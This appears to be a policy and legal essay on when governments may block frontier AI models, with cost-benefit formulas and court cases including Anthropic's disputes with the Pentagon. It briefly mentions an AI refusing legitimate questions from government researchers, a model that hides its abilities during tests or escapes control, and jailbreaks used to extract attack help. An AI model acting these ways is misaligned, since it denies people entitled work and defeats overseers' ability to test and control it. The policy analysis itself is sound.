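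The Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis developed the objection in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). Balancing assumes that interests can be measured on a common scale, and he saw no such scale for free expression and public safety, for instance. Justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Tsakyrakis also objected that judges who balance tend to weigh every interest without asking whether it deserves any weight. One of his examples is a 1994 case in which the European Court of Human Rights let Austria seize a satirical film to protect the feelings of Catholics. He thought the judges should have asked whether people have any right not to be offended, and that talk of weighing let them avoid this moral question and made their answer look technical.

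The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, the best-known defender of balancing, replied to Habermas in a postscript to the English edition of *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (2002). He argued that people can rationally judge whether an interference is light, moderate or serious, and can judge the reasons for it in the same way. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes lightly with their business, and the danger of smoking is a serious reason, so the warnings are justified. A ban on all tobacco products would be a serious interference and need a much better defence. On his view, judges can compare health with commercial freedom without a natural unit that measures both, by asking how much each matters from the standpoint of the constitution, which protects both. He later turned this into a formula.

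Alexy's reply works for easy cases like the health warnings, but it helps less when the interests on both sides are serious, as they often will be in disputes over frontier models. Two honest judges could agree on every fact about a model, and that a small chance of mass death and the loss of a widely used technology are both grave, and still rank them differently. The constitution does not rank them. Tsakyrakis is right that the judges would then be making a moral choice, and they should acknowledge that in their rulings.

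But someone has to make that choice. Leaving a model on the market also puts some people's safety below other people's interests, and a minister who decides without a test can hide preferences even more easily. The objection is a good reason to settle as much as possible before the final balance. At the necessity step, judges mostly compare two ways of achieving the same aim, so they have to weigh unlike things much less. An order with an end date, for example, clearly restricts less than the same order without one. According to Canada's Justice Department, the country's Supreme Court has only once struck down a measure that had passed every earlier step.

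The earlier steps leave room for judgment too. In Bank Mellat, the judges had the same facts but split five to four on whether the order was rational and proportionate. They disagreed mainly about how far to trust the Treasury, which a formula for weighing values would not have resolved.

### Questions to answer before a block

An official who plans to block a model could answer the following questions in writing. They combine the courts' four steps with the Commission's advice on precaution, and most need only a few sentences. In a real emergency, the official could answer the questions about the danger, the milder measures and the end date before signing, and the rest within 48 hours, the Atlantic Council's proposed deadline for getting a written finding to Congress.

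1. What specific harm should the block prevent, and which law allows officials to act against it?
2. What has anyone shown this model to do, by what test, and what is still unknown?
3. Which other models can do the same, and why does the order leave them alone?
4. How would the block reduce the danger, given the copies, rival products and users that it cannot reach?
5. Why would it not be enough to repair the safeguard, disable the dangerous function, admit only verified users or impose a shorter pause?
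6. Can the company apply the restriction as written, or will it have to cut off people whom the order does not concern?
7. Which employees, testers and defenders need continued access?
8. Who loses what if the block goes ahead, and who faces what danger if it does not?
9. Has the developer had a chance to respond and, if not, what would probably have happened during the wait?
10. What does the developer have to do to end the block, and on what date does it expire if officials do nothing?
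11. Who will gather the missing evidence, and when will officials look at it?

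## Weighing the cost of a block against the cost of a release

At the last step of the proportionality test, officials compare what people would lose if the government blocked a model with the harm they might suffer if it did not. A simple formula shows which facts matter most to this comparison but can't settle it.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the model contributes to a catastrophe during the block, L the size of the harm, and r the share of that harm the block would prevent. The expected harm is p × L without the block and p × (1 − r) × L with it. The difference is p × r × L, so if the block costs C, it is worthwhile when

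p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side of the second version is the threshold probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a block costs $50 million a week and would prevent half of the expected harm. For a harm of $1 billion, the threshold is $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion), or 10% a week. For a harm of $100 billion, it is 0.1% a week.

A weekly probability of 0.1% adds up to about 5% over a year, while 10% a week would make a catastrophe within the year almost certain. On these figures, officials should block a model to prevent a $1 billion harm only if an attack seems close.

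C covers the work that people do worse or not at all because of a block, and the security flaws that defenders fail to find. It differs from the developer's lost revenue, because a customer who switches to a rival gives the rival much of what the developer loses. The formula is limited because it requires an estimate of p, which is often little more than a guess. It also measures deaths and lost work in the same unit and leaves out who bears each loss.

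### What rival models change

If attackers can use another model instead, a block prevents less harm, so r falls and the threshold rises. The table keeps C at $50 million a week.

| Share of harm prevented (r) | Threshold for a $1 billion harm | Threshold for a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% a week | 0.1% a week |
| 10% | 50% a week | 0.5% a week |
| 2% | Never worthwhile | 2.5% a week |

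Ordinary customers can also switch to rival models, which lowers C. If C and r both fall by 80%, the threshold does not change. A model with many equivalents is therefore a poor target for a block only if attackers can replace it more easily than other users can.

In the Fable 5 case, r may have been close to zero for the weakness Amazon's researchers reported. Anthropic says that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, could produce the one attack demonstration the researchers got from Fable 5. If so, the block did almost nothing to reduce the risk from that weakness, though officials may have feared that the same technique could get more out of Fable 5.

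Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. "Capability gain" measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, which is close to r. The number of different attacks it helps with affects L. The effort an attacker needs and how easy the technique is to find both affect p. Officials could use such scores to compare cases, though it would be unwise to let developers alone set the scores.

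Officials will often have to guess r. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the tools already available.

Some developers ask a yes-or-no question instead of estimating r. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose critical threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model meets that threshold. Blocking only one would achieve little, but blocking both might prevent most of the harm. Officials should therefore estimate r both for an order against one model and for an order covering every equivalent model they can reach.

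The value of r also depends on who the attackers are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between restricting a model and publishing its weights. Well-funded attackers can steal weights, distill a hosted model or use a foreign one, while small organisations defending themselves often can't. In the baseline, which uses assumed figures, these attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and the defenders about 1.43. After a year of restriction, 39% of these attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders.

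Publishing the model would not necessarily be better. Casual criminals have few other routes to a comparable model, so a restriction delays nearly all of them. But if defenders would have used the model to stop attacks, officials have to subtract the harm those attacks cause from the harm the block prevents. If defenders would have prevented more harm than the block does, r is negative and the block makes people less safe.

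### A short block that buys a test

Officials can sometimes learn more by waiting. Economists have studied such decisions since 1974, when *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher) analyzed whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an additional value, called quasi-option value, because they can use what they learn to decide whether to develop it.

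Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 1% chance each week of causing $20 billion of harm, and if it is safe, it causes none. With C at $50 million a week and r at 0.5, the threshold is 0.5% a week. The model's overall probability of causing the harm is 0.1% a week, so a year-long block would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

Now suppose that a three-week test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Blocking it during the test costs $150 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, a net cost of $120 million. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, keeping it blocked for the other 49 weeks of the year prevents $100 million of expected harm and costs $50 million each week, for a total gain of $2.45 billion. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $245 million, so the short block is worthwhile. The block would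 stop being worthwhile if the test took six weeks.

The test must be accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose instead that it is as error-prone as the test in the earlier Bayes example, so that a positive result means only a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. The weekly probability of catastrophe is then 0.5%, exactly the threshold. Officials would gain nothing by keeping the block, so they would have wasted the $120 million.

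Officials also have to ask whether the model needs to be offline during the test. If the developer hosts it, officials can test it while people use it and block it if it fails. In the example, this exposes the public to $30 million of preventable expected harm, while the block would cost $150 million. But if the developer is about to publish the weights, officials can't take them back after a bad result. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a hosted model, unless the danger from the hosted model is already above the threshold.

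Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the wilderness whether or not they developed it. That assumption is only partly true of AI models. Some evidence comes only from using a model, as the Amazon report on Fable 5 suggests, and a total block delays that evidence.

A limited release can provide some of that evidence. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly argues that companies adopting AI can learn from a pilot project and remain free to decide later. Officials could let a few hundred known organisations use a hosted model during the test, though these users might not find what a determined attacker would.

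Blocks can do permanent damage too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. If criminals attack a hospital through a security flaw that the blocked model would have found, ending the block won't undo the attack.

The case for a longer pause depends on whether the time is used well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building better models and doing safety research. In the main scenario, developing at full speed leads to a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. If safety research is productive enough, doing it first reduces this chance to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Nobody has measured how productive the research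 is, and the 75% comes from a forecasting group's judgement. Gan also counts the danger from models already in use, which continues during a pause.

### Alexy's weight formula

Many judges would hesitate to put a dollar value on lives or free expression. In Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the legal theorist who defended balancing against Habermas offers a formula based on rough ratings:

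weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right that a measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the interest it protects. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the protected interest would suffer without the measure. Both are rated light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). W is the importance of each principle apart from the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, rated as reliable (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure is justified if it is below 1.

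Suppose officials suspend a model for a month because it might help someone attack a power grid. They rate the restriction on the developer and users as moderate and certain, and the danger as serious but only plausible. If both principles matter equally in general, the result is (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1. In Alexy's theory, this is a stalemate, and lawmakers have discretion. A year-long suspension would be a serious restriction, raising the result to 2. Officials would then need reliable evidence of the danger even to return to a stalemate. Under Alexy's second law of balancing, a heavier restriction of a right requires greater certainty about the facts that justify it.

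That rule is the most useful part of the formula for AI, because it supports a short block on weak evidence and a long one only on strong evidence. The numbers are easy to adjust. For example, if safety is generally twice as important as commercial freedom, the month-long suspension scores ½ and passes. García-Yzaguirre's *Abstract Weight Revisited* defends this general ranking as a distinct part of the argument rather than a matter of intuition, but two judges could still choose different rankings.

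Alexy's own example shows how much freedom there is in choosing the numbers. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a ban on cannabis even though it considered the evidence merely "maintainable", which Alexy scores as ½. He infers from the ruling that the ban was at most a moderate restriction, since a serious one would have been unconstitutional. This inference shows what the judges must have assumed if they followed the formula, but not whether they were right. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* also argues that his theory is only partly accurate as a description of the court's decisions, especially those striking down laws.

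The formula is also a poor fit for small probabilities. R measures how well officials know the facts, not how likely the harm is. If they had excellent evidence that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, R would be 1, and they would have to account for the low probability by lowering their rating of the danger. Alexy's three-step scale makes that adjustment very imprecise.

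### Benefits against risk in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable mitigation requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Licensed evaluators would apply this definition.

The standard has no equivalent of r. Suppose a model provides $50 million of benefits a week and has a 0.4% weekly chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $80 million a week, which exceeds the benefits, so the model fails the standard. But a block that prevented only half of that harm would save $40 million a week and cost $50 million in lost benefits. The evaluator would be right to demand better safeguards, but these figures alone would not justify the Secretary of Commerce taking the model offline.

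The test also sets no limit on how much risk a very useful model may create. A model worth $100 billion a year could pass with a 9% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, because the expected harm would be $90 billion a year. It could pass even if a cheap filter would have halved that risk. Congress should add a requirement to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

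The bill doesn't say who should estimate the benefits, and developers will tend to be optimistic about them. The Secretary doesn't have to weigh benefits at all. Congress should make the Secretary state how much harm an emergency order is likely to prevent and what losses it will cause, even if only as a range.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold formula works badly when L is enormous. Suppose a model might cause human extinction, and officials value each of about 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. L is then $80 quadrillion. With C at $50 million a week and r at 0.5, the threshold is a risk of about one in 800 million per week. No test could show that a model's risk is below that, so officials could use the formula to justify blocking any model.

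Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows how serious this problem can become when there is too little data to know how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose that a $1 billion loss has a probability of 1%, and that each loss ten times larger is ten times less likely. Every step adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the total would be about $11 million. Decades of ordinary data might not show which pattern is right.

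Weitzman's argument also assumed that money matters more to people as they become poorer. Under his assumptions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to reduce the risk of ruin. He did not recommend doing so, but concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be misleading about such dangers because the answer depends on how one treats the very worst outcomes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Extreme outcomes must remain likely enough, and people's aversion to ruin must grow without limit. Nobody acts as if the second condition were true, since we don't spend most of the world's income to remove a tiny risk from asteroids. Nordhaus also pointed out that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens.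 This last point is a good reply for hosted models but a weaker one for published weights or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position between the two. He argues that governments should pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance, but should also count the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates. Officials could express this by doubling L in the threshold formula, which would lower the threshold for a $100 billion harm from 0.1% to 0.05% a week.

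Sunstein's point about new dangers also weakens the extinction argument. If officials may rely on a one-in-800-million chance that a model will destroy humanity, its developer may rely on an equally small chance that it will help prevent an extinction-level pandemic. Since nobody can show which chance is larger, the formula gives no reason either to block the model or to release it.

### Would a minimum of evidence solve the problem?

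One solution is to ignore any danger without specific evidence. The judges in the Pfizer case did something like this when they ruled out action against a purely hypothetical risk. For an AI model, officials might have to show that it can perform a dangerous task, that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this, and that the task could plausibly lead to catastrophe. They could not block a translation program merely because nobody can prove it is harmless.

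This would stop officials from blocking models on pure speculation, but it would not set a minimum probability. If a model demonstrably helped with one step of making a virus, officials could still justify a block by multiplying a tiny chance of success by billions of deaths. The law would also need to set a probability below which they could not act.

Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and officials would have to apply it to the combined risk from all models. If 20 models each had a 0.01% chance a week of causing a catastrophe, each might fall below the limit, but together they would create a risk of about 10% a year.

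A more serious objection is that if officials needed a demonstration before taking any action, they might get one only when it was too late to respond. A model that hides its abilities during tests, or escapes in a way nobody has thought of, might give no clear warning. The 75% estimate that Gan takes from forecasters could be right even though no experiment supports it.

Harsher measures should require more evidence, as Alexy's second law suggests. Reasonable suspicion should be enough to make a developer submit to tests or keep its model on a hosted service for a few weeks. Officials should have to demonstrate a dangerous ability and give a probability range that lies mostly above the threshold before they take a model offline. When expert judgement is the only evidence of a danger, rules for all frontier developers make more sense than an order against one, since a single company's model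 would be only a small part of the risk.

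## Hearings, secret evidence and court challenges

The estimates behind a block can be badly wrong, and the developer is often best placed to show why. American law usually gives the developer a chance to do so, though perhaps only after the block has begun and without seeing all the evidence. The developer has the fewest grounds for a court challenge when the block is an export-control order, as it was in June 2026.

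### When officials may act first

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law", and it also protects companies. Due process normally requires officials to explain what they plan to do and listen to objections before they act. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors seize and destroy food they considered rotten without first giving the warehouse a hearing. The owner could sue afterwards if the food turned out to be fine.

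Since Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), courts have usually decided what procedures due process requires by weighing three factors: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to cause a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an in-person hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because such cases depend mostly on written medical reports and he would receive the missed payments if he won a later hearing.

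If the government suspends a model, the developer loses much more money than Eldridge did, and even if it wins later, it can rarely recover lost sales from the federal government. Frontier models go out of date within months, so a suspension of a few weeks can take up a large part of a model's commercial life. But a large developer can survive the loss of one product, and a court would probably have more sympathy for a disabled man without an income.

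The risk of a mistake is high because the evidence is technical and the developer knows its own system best. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Emil Michael wrote in March that the company might disable Claude or alter it during a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The judge concluded that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had told it about their concern.

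The risk of giving a developer notice of a ban depends on what the developer could do with the warning. The Treasury may freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank account without notice, because the group could otherwise empty it. A developer that is about to publish a model's weights could upload them as soon as it heard about a planned ban. But if the model is hosted, a later order could undo most of what the developer did after a warning. Officials would then need another reason to skip the hearing, such as signs that someone was already using the model for an attack.

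For a hosted model, officials should normally describe the danger in writing and give the developer at least a few hours to answer. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence before the Fable 5 order. If so, any request to fix or withdraw the model was more like an ultimatum than a hearing.

Officials who act first must offer a prompt hearing afterwards. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a test found a stimulant in one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him based on the test alone. But New York law set no deadline for a hearing and gave officials another 30 days to decide after it, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The court held that this violated due process.

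How soon the government must hold a hearing depends on the harm from delay, its reason for delaying and the likelihood of a mistake. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Supreme Court allowed bank regulators up to 90 days to hear and decide the case of a bank president they had suspended. A grand jury had already indicted him, which made it less likely that the suspension was baseless. No independent body would have checked the Secretary's preliminary finding under the FRONTIER Act, so a court might find the bill's process too slow, since a hearing and decision could take up to 40 days. Commerce officials met Anthropic's staff three days after the June order, but there is no public evidence that they offered a formal hearing.

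### Evidence the company cannot see

A company can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near US Navy training airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them, citing national security. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Ralls should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's findings, but the court held that it could still review the procedure. Ralls did not win the right to see classified evidence or to keep the wind farms, and it settled with the government in 2015.

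The same court applied this principle in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Nine days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described that ruling as requiring the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it acts, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon disclosed its reasons only after the company sued. It then filed the entire record publicly, so a need for secrecy clearly had not prevented earlier disclosure.

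This rule would help a developer much less if officials relied on the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The unclassified evidence might be a single statement that the model had failed. In Al Haramain v. Treasury (2012), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals went further and held that officials who use classified evidence should take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness. For example, they could provide an unclassified summary or show the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

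European courts can penalise unnecessary secrecy. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001 because the United Nations had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. In Kadi II (2013), the Court of Justice held that the authorities had to substantiate at least one sufficiently detailed reason for listing him. If the authorities withhold evidence on security grounds, the judges examine it themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the authorities still refuse to disclose the evidence, the judges ignore it. If it is, the court can seek a compromise, such as disclosing a summary, and it takes into account that the person could not respond fully. Kadi won because the allegations were either too vague or unsupported. The same principles should protect a developer if the European Commission restricts its model on the basis of secret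 tests.

Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared barristers who see closed material and argue for a party who isn't allowed to see it. They can press for more disclosure and challenge the government's witnesses in closed session. But once they have seen the material, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that party. This would be a serious weakness in a dispute about an AI model, because a barrister might read that Claude contained a remote shutdown switch and be unable to ask an Anthropic engineer whether it existed.

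An advocate would therefore need an independent technical expert with the same clearance. Officials could instead show the evidence to the developer's cleared employees. This may already be possible for Anthropic, because the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance before their dispute. A small developer would probably have nobody with clearance, so Congress should still provide for independent experts.

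Judges should also ask whether officials need the secret evidence at all. The UK Supreme Court reluctantly held a closed session in the Bank Mellat litigation and afterwards concluded that it had been pointless.

### What is left of court review for an export order

Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, but 50 U.S.C. 4821, part of the 2018 export-control act, exempts most of the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from the 1946 act. The exemption makes it easier to change controls quickly, but it also means that a court might do nothing about an order issued without explanation.

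The Cato Institute goes too far, though, when it argues that companies have "no way to turn to the courts". In Webster v. Doe (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act but could still challenge it under the Constitution, because Congress has to be very clear if it wants to exclude constitutional claims. Section 4821 does not explicitly exclude them.

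A company can also claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or outside their legal powers. Such claims rarely succeed. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" and limited them to cases in which an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition. It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, but no statute specifically says that it doesn't, so the law's vagueness could save Lutnick's order. Under Loper Bright (2024), judges normally decide for themselves what a vague statute means, but the Supreme Court based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act.

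To win on due process, Anthropic must also show that officials took something the Constitution protects. The government could cite Buttfield v. Stranahan (1904), a case about imported tea, in which the Supreme Court said nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is reasonable against a complaint about lost customers in France, but weaker against one about contracts with American customers, which Anthropic could not fulfil because it could obey the order only by shutting off everyone.

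Even when judges can hear a claim, they often defer to the government on national security. A strong example is TikTok v. Garland (2025), which concerned an act of Congress that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, although it assumed that the law burdened speech. The judges accepted the prediction that China might use the data of 170 million Americans for spying, without proof that it had already done so. They did not consider the classified evidence that the government had filed for the judges alone to see, and Justice Gorsuch endorsed that decision in a separate opinion.

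The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling, which a future Secretary of Commerce would certainly cite, upheld a law that Congress had passed after years of investigation and negotiation and that let the app stay online if it changed owners. Lutnick wrote a letter without public findings or conditions for lifting the order. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow because of TikTok's scale and a foreign adversary's control over it, and no foreign adversary controls Anthropic.

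Officials can withdraw an order before a judge rules and then ask the court to dismiss the case because there is nothing left to decide. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court limited this tactic by letting an American continue his lawsuit after the FBI had removed him from its No Fly List. The government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. Given Michael's October remarks about using export controls again, a court might apply the same reasoning to a developer whose model is back online.

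### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's cases over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label are the fullest test so far of how American courts treat a security measure against an AI company. The label bars a supplier from certain government work. The public could still use Claude, but the label led to many of the legal claims that blocking a model would.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, officials demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that the model was essential to the country. Amodei publicly refused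 on 26 February.

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes. Challenges to the two determinations go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

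In California, Anthropic claimed that officials had punished it for its speech, denied it a hearing, exceeded their powers and acted arbitrarily. According to Lawfare, the government replied that it no longer trusted the company and feared that undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In the opinion copied in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she described the idea that a company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government as an "Orwellian notion". Under the injunction, the Pentagon could still switch to another supplier by lawful means.

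Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything on 27 August. The statute before her, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that an open dispute about contract terms was not such a risk. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures. He had declared that none were available, but nothing in the record, including his six identical letters to congressional committees, discussed any. Anthropic lost mainly on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The California court also made its injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

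The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one.

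This statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words limited the law to hostile or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, a model safeguard can itself be a supply-chain risk. A developer could then face a Commerce Department block if its model refuses too little, and adding refusals to avoid that block could lead the Pentagon to exclude it.

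The majority also deferred to officials on the facts and the law, asking only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolving ambiguities in the government's favour because of national security, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin had treated what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as nearly irrelevant because the agency had been using a commercial version, Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggested malice.

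Here is how the main claims fared, and whether a developer could bring them against an export order.

| Claim | California court | D.C. Circuit | Against an export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for speech | Anthropic won | Government won | Possible |
| No hearing beforehand | Anthropic won | Government won | Possible, if the company shows a protected interest |
| Label did not fit the statute | Anthropic won | Government won, under a broader statute | Only for a clear breach |
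| Milder measures were available | Anthropic won | Government won | Not as an ordinary administrative claim |

On the hearing, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the government needed to act quickly and that a chance to object afterwards was enough. The urgency is hard to accept, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. It might have needed that time to replace the software while still wanting to stop new contracts at once, but after months of negotiating with Anthropic, it could surely have waited a few days for a written reply.

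On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

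The request was still pending in November, according to the latest reports. As of December 2026, one label on Anthropic has therefore been struck down and the other is in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the remaining label does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

### What the documents show about retaliation

To prove retaliation in the California case, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions. The government could still have won by showing that it would have imposed them even without that speech.

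Much of Anthropic's evidence came from officials' own statements. Hegseth's post of 27 February accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the label, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason why the risk had grown. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

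The documents also partly support the government. Michael's memo listed the contract terms before the press comments. Hegseth threatened the label two days before Amodei's public refusal and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the terms. The D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute had caused the exclusion. It reasoned that the Pentagon had never retaliated during years of advocacy by Anthropic and had kept negotiating after the company published articles on AI safety. Lin thought the negotiations showed instead that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public.

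The documents are strong evidence that Anthropic's speech was one reason for the measures. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have removed Claude from its own systems anyway, since it had an obvious commercial reason to prefer a supplier that imposed no restrictions. That reason does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude, or why military contractors were banned from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on contractors.

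The two courts reached different results partly because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from defence work. Neither court ruled on the export order against Fable 5. A judge in a case about that order could consider the February events as background, but Anthropic would need evidence that Lutnick or his department shared the Pentagon's motive.

### Whether a model counts as speech

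If a model is a form of speech, the government needs a much better reason for blocking it. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, compares the June order to the encryption controls it fought in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government said he needed an export licence. An appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

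These cases help AI developers less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The reasoning in Junger fits model weights poorly because people can read source code and learn from it, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and that even experts can barely interpret. The reasoning fits a developer's training code better, but an order against a hosted model need not restrict that code.

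The model's answers look more like speech, though it is unclear whose speech they are. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of the case. Users may have a stronger claim than the developer, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. But Lutnick's order formally applied only to foreigners. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, though those living in the United States do.

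If a court treated a model as speech, blocking its release would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on expression before publication. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, even though the government said publication would harm national security. But the presumption has limits. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only public sources. The judge feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

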